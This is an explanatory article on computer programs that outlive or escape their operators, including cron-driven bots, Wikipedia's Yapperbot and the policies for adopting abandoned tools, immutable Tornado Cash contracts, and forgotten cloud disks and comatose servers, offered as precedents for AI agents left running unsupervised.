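# Abandoned bots, forgotten cloud workloads and immutable smart contracts as precedents for unsupervised AI

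## What it means for a program to be abandoned

Computer programs often keep running after the people who set them up have died, changed jobs or forgotten about them. Social-media accounts keep posting, unused rented servers keep drawing power, and computer worms keep spreading without direction. A program's operator is the person or organisation that set it running and can normally stop it. When an operator is no longer involved, people ask what keeps the program running and who, if anyone, can clean it up. They now ask the same about AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that take actions through tools over many steps. Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard Law School warned in The Atlantic in 2024 about agents left running, and discussed them again in an interview with Kevin Frazier and Jen Patja, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (2024).

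### One scheduled job, day by day

In an invented case, a woman dies on a Tuesday in March while renting a small server for a few dollars a month. She uses the server only to run a program that looks up the day's tide times for her harbour every morning at seven and posts them to a social-media account. The program is a bot, meaning that it posts, edits or trades through an account without a person approving each action.

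On Wednesday at seven, a scheduled job posts the tide times as usual. A scheduled job is a command that a computer starts by itself at set times, and on Unix-like machines a background program called cron starts it. Each job has a line in an instruction file, with five fields for minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week, followed by the command (Vixie, 2012, *crontab(5)*). Cron checks the lines once a minute and runs any command whose fields match the current time. The tide job's line would begin `0 7 * * *`, where an asterisk matches every value. The command runs under the account of the user who owns the file, whether or not that user has logged in lately.

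If the command prints anything, such as an error message, cron mails it to the file's owner unless the owner has set another address. So from Wednesday on, any warning that the job is failing goes to a mailbox no one reads. Restarting the server doesn't end the job either. An older Unix manual page, *CRON(8)*, notes that "cron never exits" and recommends launching it from the machine's start-up script, so cron restarts whenever the machine does.

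Nothing could change before the first of April, when the rent is due. Suppose she used DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers. According to its help page *Late Payments*, last edited in May 2026, the company charges the customer's card on the first of each month for the month before. Her card works in April and May, but then her bank learns of her death and closes the account, so the June charge fails. DigitalOcean tries any other payment method on file. If none works, it marks the account past due, emails the owner and blocks the creation of new servers, but the existing server keeps running and the tide times keep appearing. If the debt stays unpaid for longer, the company powers the server down and the posts stop. It may later delete the contents permanently. DigitalOcean does not publish how long each stage lasts, but some smaller hosts give deadlines. VPSDime deletes a server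 and its data once an invoice is ten days overdue, and Nexcess does the same after 28 days.

All of this depends on when the card failed, not when she died. A card on a joint account with a living husband might keep working for years.

Even if payment continues, the job can no longer post once its credential stops working. A credential is a password, key, token or certificate that a service accepts as proof of permission, in this case permission to use the social network account. Some credentials end on a fixed date and some lapse through disuse. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, applies both rules. According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, it revokes a token on its expiry date, if the owner set one, and revokes a personal access token that has gone a year without use. A disuse rule of this sort would never stop the tide job, even if its operator had died,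 because the job uses its token every morning and so restarts the year.

The job also needs another service to accept its requests. Programs usually post through an API, an interface that lets one program use another service. Whoever runs the service can change or close that interface. The owner of botsin.space, a social-media server set up in 2017 for bots, announced that it would switch to read-only mode some time after mid-December 2024, which would keep old posts up but block new ones.

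To keep working, a program therefore needs four things: a machine that starts it, someone who pays for the machine, credentials that other services still accept, and an interface that still responds. A program that uses no outside service needs only the first two. Without the machine, or the money for it, the program stops. If a credential is no longer valid or an interface has closed, cron still starts the command each morning and the command still sends its request, but the service rejects it, so someone is paying for a program that achieves nothing. A follower of the tide account could not tell these situations apart, because she would see only that the posts had ended.

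The operator is not on that list. Her role is to renew the four things when they lapse, so how long a program outlasts her depends mostly on how long it can run without renewal. Simple bots can run for a long time without it. Darius Kazemi, a prolific maker of Twitter bots, said in Splinter's *What happens to a Twitter bot after its maker dies?* that some of his had run for about three years without his touching them. The article concluded that their survival depended on his credit card and no longer on him. Kazemi thought they might break because of trouble with his web host or a change to an API, which are failures of the machine and of the interface.

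A host can also treat inactivity as a sign that no one is looking after a program. GitHub runs scheduled jobs on its own machines for code that a user keeps in a repository, the site's name for a project folder. If the repository is public, GitHub disables those jobs after 60 days without activity in it, according to its *Disable and enable workflows*. If the woman in the example had kept her tide job in such a repository and no one had touched the project, the job could have stopped in May while her card still worked. DigitalOcean's enforcement process, by contrast, begins with an unpaid balance. How long the same code keeps running can therefore depend on the host, which she probably chose for other reasons.

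### Abandoned, forgotten and unstoppable programs

An abandoned program is one that is still running, or still able to run, and whose operator has died, left or cannot be reached. The tide job meets this definition after her death. It still does after the host powers the server down, as long as the host hasn't deleted anything, because someone with her login could pay the balance and switch the server back on.

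A forgotten program has an operator who still exists but no longer knows or remembers that it runs. *Bots, bespoke code, and the materiality of software platforms* (Geiger, 2014) describes a possible example. R. Stuart Geiger, a researcher who studied Wikipedia and wrote bots for it, ran AfDStatBot on a desktop computer in his apartment in Washington, DC. The bot tracked Wikipedia's debates over which articles to delete, and it had logged 23,240 nominations by 1 June 2009, the last day of his lease. He shut the computer down while clearing out the apartment, and he writes that he does not know whether he remembered the bot was running on it. If he didn't, AfDStatBot was a forgotten program in its last hours, even though Geiger was standing next to the computer and had complete power over the bot.

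A program is easier to forget when its owner doesn't see the computer it runs on. The rented server in the tide example would normally be a virtual machine, which the glossary entry *VM* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines as "a simulated environment created by virtualization". It is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with several others. Because it has no plug of its own, a customer who moves house does not disconnect it by accident.

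An unstoppable program is one that no one, including its operator, has the technical power to stop. The clearest examples are certain smart contracts. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. It runs when someone sends it a transaction, and the sender pays for the computation, so the developer doesn't have to pay to keep it running. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a US appeals court opinion, describes the contracts behind Tornado Cash, a service that pools and shuffles cryptocurrency deposits to hide where the money came from. Its developers could at first rewrite the contracts that hold the pools. In 2020 they permanently gave up that ability in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Since then, no one has been able to alter, remove or control those contracts. Dutch authorities later arrested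 one of the developers and US prosecutors indicted two others, but none of the three could have shut down the pools, even under a court order.

An abandoned program has no operator, a forgotten program has an operator who no longer pays attention to it, and an unstoppable program has no means of control. A program with no one in charge may still be stoppable. No one is in charge of the tide job, but either the hosting company could power down its server or the social network could close its account. Bot developers on Wikipedia customarily provide a way to stop their bots. The public page of Geiger's bot, for example, had a large red power button that any administrator could use to halt it. The Tornado Cash pools are the reverse case, since the authorities could name their developers but the pools had no such button. A forgotten program becomes abandoned if its operator dies without remembering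 it, and an unstoppable contract becomes abandoned as well when the last of its developers is gone.

The distinction matters most for cleanup. If a program is forgotten, finding the operator and reminding them may be enough. Cleaning up an abandoned program requires someone else who controls one of the four needs and is willing to use that control on property that isn't theirs. Neither approach works for an unstoppable program, so people can only change how they deal with it or change the system it runs on.

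An old program that is still running may fit none of these headings, because its operator may know about it and choose to keep it. Matt Waite, a journalism professor in Nebraska, had a bot, written by one of his students, that produced garbled imitations of his tweets. It ran on a Raspberry Pi, a very small, cheap computer, in his office. In OpenNews' *Die, Bot, Die!*, Waite admits that when he taught a course on making bots, he never thought about how to end them. His own had been running for nearly 120 days when he wrote the piece. He could have stopped it by deleting one line from cron's file or unplugging the computer, and he had good reasons to, since it had pestered lawyers he respected with odd messages. He stopped it from addressing other people but kept it running because he still sometimes found it funny.

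The border between an AI agent and an ordinary bot is not sharp. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, looks for four properties rather than choosing among competing definitions. An agent has to work with little human oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, change things in the world through tools, and cope with new or loosely worded tasks. In practice, it had to make at least three tool calls in a row without help, among other requirements. The tide job has the first property, and arguably the third in a small way, but it has no goal that it could pursue by another route. When the social network changes its API, the tide job fails the same way every morning, whereas an agent might try something else. Agents do still depend on outside services. The Index found that nearly all of the 30 rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models,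 and where such a model runs on its developer's servers, the agent needs that interface to keep working and usually needs someone to pay for it.

### Which cases leave a record

The documented cases of programs outlasting their operators are a biased sample. AfDStatBot's Wikipedia history shows daily activity until half past five on the afternoon of 1 June 2009 and then nothing. The reason it stopped is public only because its maker was an academic who, years later, wanted an example for an article about software. Most people who unplug a computer running a bot don't publish an account of it. In a 2014 securities filing cited by Splinter, Twitter put the number of its automated users at 23 million. The individual bots whose endings anyone has described are a tiny fraction of that number.

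The endings that do get noticed are also unrepresentative. In January 2011, ClueBot NG, a bot that fights vandalism, made 13.7 percent of all edit reversals on Wikipedia. Geiger and a colleague found that when the volunteer-run servers hosting it went down for days at a time that spring, editors took almost twice as long to remove bad content. A bot that mattered to nobody could have vanished in the same week without anyone looking into it. If a program keeps running for ten years, somebody may come across it at any point in that time and tell the story. The known cases can therefore show that long survival is possible and how it happens, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. Measuring that would require starting from a full list of programs and following every one.

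There is little evidence for the story that the University of North Carolina lost a working server behind a wall. In April, The Register's *Missing Novell server discovered after four years* (2001) reported that the university had lost track of a server that was working perfectly, and that staff followed the network cable and found that maintenance workers had sealed the machine behind a wall. A contributor to the question-and-answer page *Did a computer server get accidentally walled in* traced the story to a very short, unsourced item in InformationWeek from two days earlier. The same contributor quotes Judson Knott, the director of academic computing at the university's Chapel Hill campus, who called it an urban legend about a month after it appeared and added that he would have fired any administrator who lost a server for four years. Knott had an obvious motive to deny the story, since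 it would have embarrassed him, but he was a named official and the InformationWeek item cited no source.

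## Bots that kept posting after their operators died or disappeared

Abandoned programs are usually poorly documented. Wikipedia's bots are an exception, because the site stores every edit they make and the volunteers who look after them have many of their arguments on public pages. The fullest account of a bot outlasting its operator comes from Wikipedia.

### Yapperbot

When Wikipedia editors can't settle a question, they may open a request for comment, which asks uninvolved editors for their views. People who join Wikipedia's comment request service sign up by topic and set a monthly limit on invitations, which is one by default. A bot picks names at random and leaves each person an invitation on their talk page, the public message board for their account. Yapperbot took on this job in 2020.

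An editor called Naypta built and operated the bot, then disappeared within months. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Naypta* (2020), a profile page on the site where the organisation behind Wikipedia tracks its software work, shows an account opened on 23 April 2020. The last entry, from 22 July, is a routine question about how a statistics tool counted certain edits, with no sign that Naypta was about to leave. Volunteers who keep Wikipedia's list of core bots, those whose loss would disrupt the site, wrote that the operator "has vanished since 2020".

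Yapperbot ran on Toolforge, where Wikimedia hosts volunteers' programs free of charge, so it could not be shut down over an unpaid bill. Its operator, Naypta, left behind five jobs that were still scheduled long after Naypta became inactive. The cron file that lists them is preserved in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Migrate yapperbot from Toolforge GridEngine to Toolforge Kubernetes*, a ticket about the bot's later move to a new system. The frs job sent out the invitations at half past every hour, uncurrenter ran every hour on the hour, wikidatable ran twice a day, and scantag ran every five minutes. The fifth job, pruner, ran at six on Monday evenings. Naypta described pruner as a way to remove inactive editors from sign-up lists and notify them in *Bots/Requests for approval/Yapperbot 4* (2020), a request to Wikipedia's bot approvers.

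Not counting pruner, 338 job starts were scheduled each day, and 288 of them were for scantag. The scantag command included the option `--sandbox`, which suggests that Naypta was still testing it. If so, most of the Yapperbot jobs that Toolforge started after 2020 were runs of a program that Naypta had not finished testing.

Yapperbot's host, Wikimedia's cloud team, ended its run by replacing Grid Engine, the system that distributed Toolforge's jobs among its computers, with a newer one called Kubernetes. The team had opened a ticket asking the bot's maintainer, Naypta, to move it or shut it down, but Naypta never replied. By 28 January 2024, subscribers had received no invitations for over a month, according to a notice preserved on Wikipedia's *User talk:Snow Rise* (2024). The bot had apparently outlasted its operator by nearly three and a half years.

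An editor then asked on the ticket whether the bot needed adopting, since people on the English Wikipedia still liked using it. Someone tentatively offered to take it over. In the meantime Legoktm, a volunteer developer, found the old schedule in the tool's account, in a file named `crontab.grid_stopped`. The programs needed no other software, so Legoktm only had to rewrite the schedule's five lines in the new system's format. Legoktm called the result an emergency stopgap.

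On the first attempt, at 06:30 on 21 February 2024, Wikipedia rejected the bot's message to an editor because of an invalid token, a short code that must accompany each edit to show that it comes from a logged-in session. Many more of these errors followed. Legoktm put the problem off until the next day, found that it had gone away overnight, and closed the ticket without learning the cause. Naypta's credentials evidently still worked after the system that used them had stopped working.

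Legoktm had revived all five jobs at once. On 7 March the volunteer who hoped to take over the bot pointed out that another bot, ProcBot, appeared to have taken on the work of one of them, uncurrenter, and asked whether someone should disable the revived job. The ticket contains no answer. Restarting an old program from its old schedule brings back every task its operator last scheduled, including work that others have since taken on. Any duplication here probably did little harm, but nobody had checked for it before the restart.

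The same volunteer's comments on Wikimedia Phabricator (2024) show that a proper handover went slowly. At the end of March they still couldn't open the folder with the most important code. On 4 April they asked for read-only access to the files, saying they didn't need the password yet and were new to Go, the bot's programming language. A copy of the core-bots list from April 2025 still described the adoption as "slowly in the works for months". Two months later the service's page still listed Yapperbot as the bot sending the invitations. Neither page identifies a new operator, so the last person publicly known to have kept the service running is Legoktm, who meant to do so only briefly.

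### Two operators who died

Naypta may well be alive. Where an operator is known to have died, the evidence that the bot carried on is much weaker.

*Hasteur and Brian McNeil* (2020), an obituary in Wikipedia's in-house newspaper, The Signpost, reported that the editor Hasteur had died that June of illnesses related to COVID-19. He had made over 30,000 contributions in 12 years and ran two bots, HasteurBot and DRN clerk bot. The obituary does not mention whether either bot was running when he died, or for how long afterwards, so it does not establish that either kept editing after his death. The dates in HasteurBot's edit log would show whether that bot did.

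The other case comes from Twitter, where users can attach explanatory notes to other people's posts and rate one another's notes. Birdwatch Archive (2023), a collection of these notes, includes one from 20 March 2023 in which an anonymous user wrote that an account's owner was a friend who had died in 2020 and that "his bot lives on". The note linked to a funeral home's memorial page. It never received enough ratings to move past the status "needs more ratings".

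A memorial page is evidence that a man died, but it doesn't show that a program wrote the post or that nobody had maintained the program since. A relative or colleague could have been paying for the server. The claim is still plausible. If it is accurate, the bot ran without its owner for between two and slightly over three years, about as long as Darius Kazemi's bots ran untouched. Twitter ended free API access that spring, so a bot still running when the note was written might not have lasted much longer.

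Some dead people's accounts post again because a living person has taken them over. In 2016 someone hijacked the Twitter account of David Carr, a New York Times columnist who had died the year before, and used it to post spam. Relatives also take over accounts to share memorials or news. Unlike an abandoned bot, these accounts are run by someone who chose to post and could stop. Followers may find it hard to tell the two apart, since all they see is a new message under a dead person's name.

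### Why living operators leave bots on

Well-documented cases of bots that outlived their operators are even rarer on Reddit, Mastodon and the chat networks. The creator of BisqBot, one chat bot whose end was recorded, was alive to switch it off. The forum post *BisqBot is gone* recalls that the creator wrote the bot in about 1996 as a personal toolbox for IRC, an early internet chat system, and had kept it close ever since. After finally having "pulled the plug", the creator felt teary-eyed and found this weird.

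Matt Waite, the journalism professor whose student had built a bot to imitate him, listed five reasons to end a bot in a 2015 article for OpenNews: its news story is over, too few people follow it, it behaves erratically, it embarrasses the organisation behind it, or the joke has worn off. He thought the first was the easiest to act on, because time spent repairing such a bot goes into something no one cares about. For the second, he recommended measuring the bot against a target, such as a number of followers, though he admitted that a small but devoted audience might be worth keeping when a bot costs almost nothing to run.

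He then checked his own bot against the list. It clearly met one condition, erratic behavior, and he left it on. It might also have met a second, harm to his reputation, because its 100 or so followers included a senior administrator at his university and a campus research lab, and he couldn't tell whether they knew he hadn't written its gibberish.

Unlike an absent operator, Waite knew what his bot was posting and had just written down the reasons for stopping it. His list depends on someone noticing that the audience has drifted away or that the joke is stale, and it doesn't include the operator's own death or departure. When a bot costs almost nothing to run, its operator rarely has to decide whether to keep it going, so many bots probably pass from neglected to abandoned without any change in what they do.

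### How administrators stop a wiki bot

Wikipedia's editors require more of bot operators than Twitter did. Their bot policy makes operators responsible for every edit their bots make and for repairing any damage. As a condition of running any bot, operators must also ensure that questions about it are answered promptly and civilly. An operator who has disappeared cannot meet these requirements.

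Even so, the policy's inactivity rule does not cover a bot like Yapperbot. A bot loses its authorisation under this rule only if both it and its operator have made no edits or other logged actions for two years, so a bot that edits every week stays authorised however long its operator has been away. Anyone invoking the rule must first give a week's notice on the bots noticeboard and on the operator's talk page. If the operator returns after the bot has lost its authorisation, they must apply for approval again.

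Such a bot is easy to stop if it starts causing trouble. Under the policy, editors should first try the bot's stop button, if it has one, and then talk to the operator. If there is no button, or the matter is urgent, they should request a block at the administrators' noticeboard and notify the operator. Any administrator can then block the account. The grounds include running without approval, doing work outside the approved task, breaking the bot policy and editing while logged out. The operator doesn't have to agree, so an administrator can block the bot even if its operator has disappeared.

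A Wikipedia block stops the bot's account from editing but doesn't stop its program, so the job keeps starting and Wikipedia rejects its edits. The tide job's expired credential had a similar effect. For Wikipedia's readers, the result is the same as if the bot were switched off, but only the operator or the host can end the job itself.

An operator's silence alone is arguably not reason enough for a block, even though answering questions is a condition of running a bot. The procedure for unresponsive operators concerns bots that are "still causing issues", whereas Yapperbot's users wanted more of its messages and asked for it back when it stopped.

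### Taking over an abandoned tool

Any administrator can stop a bot, but keeping one running requires access to its code and its account on the host, and the code is often stored alongside the old operator's passwords. For years Toolforge, then called Tool Labs, had no procedure for giving a new maintainer this access. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add new maintainer to tools.drtrigonbot and tools.asurabot*, a user who wanted to revive an old bot reached its operator, DrTrigon. He replied that after so long he no longer remembered how to configure the tool, and he asked the administrators to add the user as a maintainer. They couldn't, because no policy allowed it, so the user had to explain to DrTrigon how to add a maintainer himself.

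The rules grew out of a similar request by an editor called Cyberpower678, who wanted to take over another developer's tools. Volunteers began discussing how that should work in early 2015. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Set up process / criteria for taking over abandoned tools* shows that the discussion then stalled for about a year, with several people asking whether anyone would take charge of it. In September 2016 a developer, bd808, drafted two policies and put them up for comment and then a vote. When the votes were counted on 11 December, a right-to-fork policy had passed by 29 to 2 and an abandoned-tool policy by 19 to 4. Forking a program means copying its code and developing the copy separately, which leaves the original and its owner alone. Taking over someone's tool is more intrusive, which may be why that policy drew more opposition.

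Wikitech's *Help:Toolforge/Abandoned tool policy* describes two last-resort steps, adoption and usurpation. Adoption adds a new maintainer alongside the old one. It is allowed when a tool has been broken for 14 days or its maintainers have been inactive on every Wikimedia project for 28 days. The applicant must notify the old maintainers on their talk pages, and by email where possible, then wait 14 days for objections. By this test, Yapperbot was open to adoption by early 2021 at the latest, but nobody seems to have applied until it broke.

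Usurpation removes the old maintainers under stricter conditions. The adopted tool must work for at least 90 days and have at least two active maintainers, and its code and basic installation steps must be public. The old maintainers then get another notice and 30 days to object. Requiring a second maintainer addresses the underlying problem, because a tool with two active maintainers isn't abandoned when one of them leaves.

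Before an adopter gets access, a committee of volunteers who have signed a confidentiality agreement searches the tool's files and removes passwords and other secrets. If it leaves any in place, it must warn the relevant Wikipedia groups that someone else now holds them. In December 2025, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Adoption request for fezcollector*, an adopter asked to keep the tool's login for a chat network. A committee member refused because the login might open channels that the adopter had no right to enter. The member wrote, "I'm not going to leave you with someone else's credentials". The handover took about a day once the committee started work.

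Removing the passwords protects the absent operator and everyone who trusted them, but it also stops whatever still works. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Adoption request for "request" tool* documents one example, a tool that runs FNBot. One of its jobs measures the backlog of unreviewed changes on the German Wikipedia. That job last succeeded on 10 June 2024, shortly after developers removed a database table it relied on, and users took a while to notice. When one of them applied in March 2025 to adopt the tool and fix the bug, the committee first had to decide whether anyone could legally change code that carried no licence. It relied on a clause in Toolforge's terms of use that applies a standard open-source licence by default. The clause dated from May 2023, and the operator had logged in after that.

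The committee then found FNBot's main account password in the files. Deleting it would have stopped every part of the bot until the adopter set up a new account, and most parts were still running smoothly. The adopter put off the adoption and later asked to see the code without the secrets, which bd808 suggested handling as a right-to-fork request. The adoption request remained stalled, and FNBot kept editing with the password of an operator who no longer maintained it. Leaving the bot running was sensible for its users in any given month, but the known bug remained and the tool had no active maintainer.

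Instead of adopting an abandoned bot, other volunteers have a different bot do its work. According to Wikipedia's *User:cyberbot I*, Cyberpower678 runs a bot that does jobs previous maintainers no longer do. The page credits four earlier authors. Legobot, which maintains the lists of open requests for comment that Yapperbot depends on, is on its third operator. A replacement bot doesn't need access to the old one's files or passwords. But its operator may be unable to switch off the original, and someone may later restart a dormant original, as Legoktm did with uncurrenter.

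All these arrangements depend on a capable person volunteering. An early critic noted in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Make sure abandoned useful tools are properly advertised* that most people who use a tool are not developers and could not maintain it. Commenters there proposed a public list of tools that needed a maintainer. The move away from Grid Engine exposed other tools in the same position as Yapperbot. One of them, discussed in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Usurp and move phabricator-bug-status to the Toolforge Jobs Framework*, was about 30 lines of ordinary code and supplied a feature used on several wikis. Its maintainer had not edited since 2019, so even this small program needed someone to take it over, replace its keys and move it.

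Toolforge's policy also covers only bots hosted on Toolforge, and some of the bots on the core list run on their operators' personal computers. SineBot, which adds missing signatures to comments, has unpublished code and an operator who is not very active, and the list's editors don't know where it runs. Any administrator could block SineBot within minutes, but if it stopped by itself and its operator didn't come back, someone would have to write a new one.

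## Servers and cloud resources that run with no one using them

Readers may notice when a public bot breaks, but an old test server inside a company usually has no one watching it, and the company pays for it along with everything else it rents. Most such servers run programs that are forgotten rather than abandoned, since the company still exists and could quickly switch them off. The tide job stopped because a bank closed one woman's account. Company accounts rarely close that way, so their payments can keep an unused server running for years without anyone deciding to keep it.

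### What stays on the bill after a project ends

Cloud providers rent out the parts of a computer system separately. Besides a virtual machine, a customer may rent a disk that the machine reaches over the network, a snapshot (a saved copy of a disk), a fixed internet address and a load balancer, which spreads incoming requests over several machines. The provider charges for each part until the customer deletes it, so a customer who deletes only the machine may still have to pay most of the bill.

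Suppose a small firm tries out a booking website on DigitalOcean and drops the idea after a few months. The site ran on a $4-a-month machine, a size listed in DigitalOcean's *Billing Release Notes* in July 2022. The site also used a 100 GiB disk (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte), a 50 GiB snapshot of that disk, a fixed IP address and the smallest load balancer. An employee deletes the machine and moves on to other work.

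DigitalOcean charges $0.10 per GiB a month for the disk, whether or not a machine is using it (*Volume Pricing*, which the company last checked in November 2026). It charges $0.06 per GiB a month for the snapshot (*Snapshots Pricing*) and $12 a month for the load balancer (*Load Balancers Pricing*). The address is free while it points to a machine and costs $5 a month once it doesn't (*Reserved IPs Pricing*).

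| Resource | Per month before deletion | Per month after deletion | Over the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | $4 | $0 | $0 |
| Disk, 100 GiB | $10 | $10 | $120 |
| Snapshot, 50 GiB | $3 | $3 | $36 |
| Fixed address | $0 | $5 | $60 |
| Load balancer | $12 | $12 | $144 |
| Total | $29 | $30 | $360 |

Deleting the machine raises the monthly bill by a dollar, because the unused address costs more than the machine did. Over the next year, the firm pays $360 for a website that no longer exists.

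The employee could have avoided some of this. When a customer deletes a machine, DigitalOcean shows boxes for also deleting its disks and snapshots, but leaves them unticked. Ticking them would have saved $156. The help page mentions no box for the address or the load balancer. DigitalOcean's *Destroy with associated resources* describes a function that a customer's own software can use to look up what each leftover would cost per month. The software can also delete a machine and everything associated with it through a single web address, which ends in the word "dangerous". DigitalOcean evidently worries more about customers deleting too much than too little, which is sensible because a customer can recover from an extra $10 charge but perhaps not from losing the only copy of its data. Automated backups, however, expire four weeks after their creation without anyone having to delete them.

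When a customer deletes a machine on AWS, Amazon's cloud business, what survives depends on details that the person deleting it may never have known. According to AWS's *How instance termination works*, an extra disk attached while creating the machine survives by default if it was attached through the website, but is deleted with the machine if it was attached by a typed command. A disk attached later survives either way. AWS detaches a fixed address from the deleted machine but doesn't release it, and charges $0.005 an hour for an idle address, or about $44 a year. The machine soon disappears from the customer's list, so someone who later finds the disk may have nothing to explain what it was for.

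AWS's charges are similar. The firm's disk and snapshot would cost about €145 a year at the example prices in *Amazon Elastic Block Store*, a page for European customers. A load balancer that received no traffic would add about €233 a year. For some newer disk types, AWS charges only for the data stored, according to *Amazon EBS features*. This makes an empty forgotten disk much cheaper but saves little on one full of old files.

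An unexpected cloud charge can come from a change in pricing rather than a forgotten resource. In *Unexpected VPC charges on my monthly bill*, a question on AWS's help forum, a customer asked about a charge for the private network that connects their machines. Someone replied that AWS had just begun charging for all public addresses, not mainly idle ones, and that this could explain the amount. The customer may have been using the address all along. RIPE Labs' *AWS introduces charges for public IPv4 use* had warned that the new fee could bring unexpected costs, especially where a machine had a public address it didn't need. DigitalOcean's *Reserved IPs Release Notes* record a similar change in 2020, when charges for unassigned addresses began to appear on invoices. Such fees can also reveal forgotten resources, because an address that used to be free gets its own line on the bill.

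Public bodies have also paid for cloud services they didn't use. The US Environmental Protection Agency Office of Inspector General's *Cloud Oversight Resulted in Unsubstantiated and Missed Opportunities for Savings* (2014) reported unused and undelivered services at the agency, which was spending millions on the cloud. But staff may have ordered the unused services and never started them, so the audit isn't clear evidence of forgetting either.

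### How many servers nobody uses

The best-known figures come from *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are 'Comatose'* (2015), by Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at Stanford University, and Jon Taylor of Anthesis, a consultancy. They examined 2014 data on nearly 4,000 physical servers and classed 30 percent as comatose, meaning that they had delivered no information or computing services for at least six months. Servers waiting to enter service were not counted as comatose. The data came from five data centres, all customers of TSO Logic, a company that sold software for finding this kind of waste.

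Koomey and Taylor then applied the 30 percent to an estimated 35 million servers worldwide, which gave about 10 million comatose ones. Five data centres are a small sample for a worldwide estimate. They took their electricity figures from a 2012 industry contest, whose participants identified about 20,000 comatose servers. Switching those off saved about 5 megawatts, or 250 watts per server, plus 4 megawatts for cooling and other infrastructure.

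*Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (Koomey and Taylor, 2017) repeated the exercise with data from 2015. The sample had grown to more than 16,000 physical servers and 32,000 virtual machines, according to Koomey in *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week*. TSO Logic's software checked every five minutes for network, user, processor or memory activity. Koomey and Taylor classed a server as active if it was active at least 5 percent of the time, idle if it was active only occasionally, and comatose if it showed no activity in six months. About 25 percent of the physical servers and 30 percent of the virtual machines were comatose.

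The 25 percent figure is adjusted to describe companies that had done nothing about the problem. Koomey and Taylor combined 2014 data from the original facilities with 2015 data from seven new ones, where 23 percent of servers were comatose. They left out the 2015 data from the original facilities that remained in the study, where managers had seen the first results and only 8 percent of servers were still comatose. With those data included, the overall share was about 20 percent. Koomey and Taylor's figure for virtual machines is higher than 25 percent, even though it includes the facilities that had cleaned up. Many people in the industry had expected virtual machines to eliminate the waste, since several can share one physical server. About a tenth of the physical servers set up to host them were also comatose.

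Koomey and Taylor wrote that the six months contained 5,760 quarter-hour intervals, but that is only 60 days. Either the software recorded about a third of the period or the printed number is wrong. If the software recorded only 60 days, it could have missed servers that run a job once every three months.

Twelve facilities that share one software supplier can't represent all the world's data centres, and Koomey and Taylor advised caution until larger samples existed. A company that buys software for finding waste may have more waste than others, or less because it pays closer attention, so it is hard to say which way the sample is biased. The data are also more than a decade old and describe corporate data centres, where a company often owns its servers and gets no monthly bill for each one.

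The count of comatose servers also differs from a count of forgotten programs, because it includes spare servers that a company bought and never needed, and leaves out forgotten programs that are still busy. If a nightly job spent an hour and a quarter copying a database that no one reads, its server would have counted as active. The tide job works for a few seconds each morning, so its server would have counted as idle at most, not comatose, however long its operator had been dead.

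### Newer estimates of cloud waste

Flexera (2026), which sells software for managing technology costs, announced that 29 percent of cloud spending was wasted, the first rise in five years, and linked the rise to AI workloads. This widely reported figure comes from a survey of 753 people who use cloud services or make decisions about them. TechInformed's *AI workloads drive estimated cloud waste to 29%* explains that the respondents themselves estimated how much spending was avoidable or delivered nothing useful. Respondents can't knowingly count a disk they have forgotten, and their estimates may include machines that are in use but larger than necessary, so the figure's similarity to Koomey and Taylor's 30 percent from 2014 is probably a coincidence.

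The closest thing to a current measurement of unused resources comes from Lucidity, which sells storage software. Its *Cloud Storage Waste Statistics 2026* draws on more than 600 company assessments covering over 100 petabytes of storage, and reports that the average company used about 30 percent of the disk space it paid for. Lucidity lists disks attached to no machine and disks with no read or write activity among the main kinds of waste, and the booking website's disk would be both. But the unused 70 percent also includes free space on disks in daily use, so the forgotten share must be smaller. The sample may also overstate waste, because companies that ask for an assessment may already suspect a problem.

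Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reported in *State of Cloud Costs* that 83 percent of its customers' spending on containers (programs packaged so that several can share a machine) went to idle resources. APMdigest's *The State of Cloud Costs 2024* splits the figure into 54 percentage points for groups of machines larger than their programs needed and 29 points for programs that reserved more than they used. Most of this spending probably went to spare capacity for programs that people still want.

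Researchers with access to providers' own records have measured usage in more detail, but over periods too short to identify a comatose server. *Coach* (2025) followed more than a million virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud for two weeks in May 2024. It distinguishes capacity that the provider hasn't sold, capacity that it can't sell because the server has run out of another resource, and capacity that customers rent but don't use. Only the last could include forgotten machines. *The SAP Cloud Infrastructure Dataset* (2025) covers 30 days at SAP, a German software company. Most virtual machines there used a fraction of the processor capacity allotted to them, but a large proportion used more than 85 percent of their memory. Many working machines would therefore look unused if judged by processor use alone.

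*Reduce your cloud carbon footprint with new Active Assist recommendations* (Wei and Melnyk, 2022) reported that Google analyzed all its cloud customers in 2021 and found whole projects that seemed idle, which were responsible for over 600 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. It gave no count of these projects and no total for comparison, so the share of projects that were idle is unknown. None of these newer figures updates Koomey and Taylor's, because none gives the share of machines that have done nothing for months.

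### Why nobody deletes them

Koomey and Taylor thought the necessary changes had less to do with technology than with management practices, information flows and incentives. They added in 2017 that many companies didn't know how many servers they had.

In the booking website example, the employee who created the disk knows what is on it, but the $10 charge goes to someone in accounts who can't tell an old disk from one that holds this year's orders. If the employee's own budget doesn't cover the disk, keeping it costs her nothing. The person who handles the bills can know even less about servers in the company's own building, because their electricity may be part of the bill for the whole site.

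Suppose there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the disk holds the only copy of something the firm would have to spend $5,000 to rebuild. The expected loss from deleting it is $50, and keeping it costs $120 a year, so the firm should delete it. But the employee gets none of the savings, and she could be blamed if the disk turns out to matter, because everyone will know who deleted it. Keeping it is safer for her, and safer still for whoever takes over her job, who will know even less about what it contains.

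Sometimes the firm is better off leaving an unused resource alone too. The snapshot costs $36 a year, and an engineer who spends an hour asking colleagues about it probably costs the firm more. A few hundred such snapshots would cost thousands of dollars a year, but none is worth investigating on its own.

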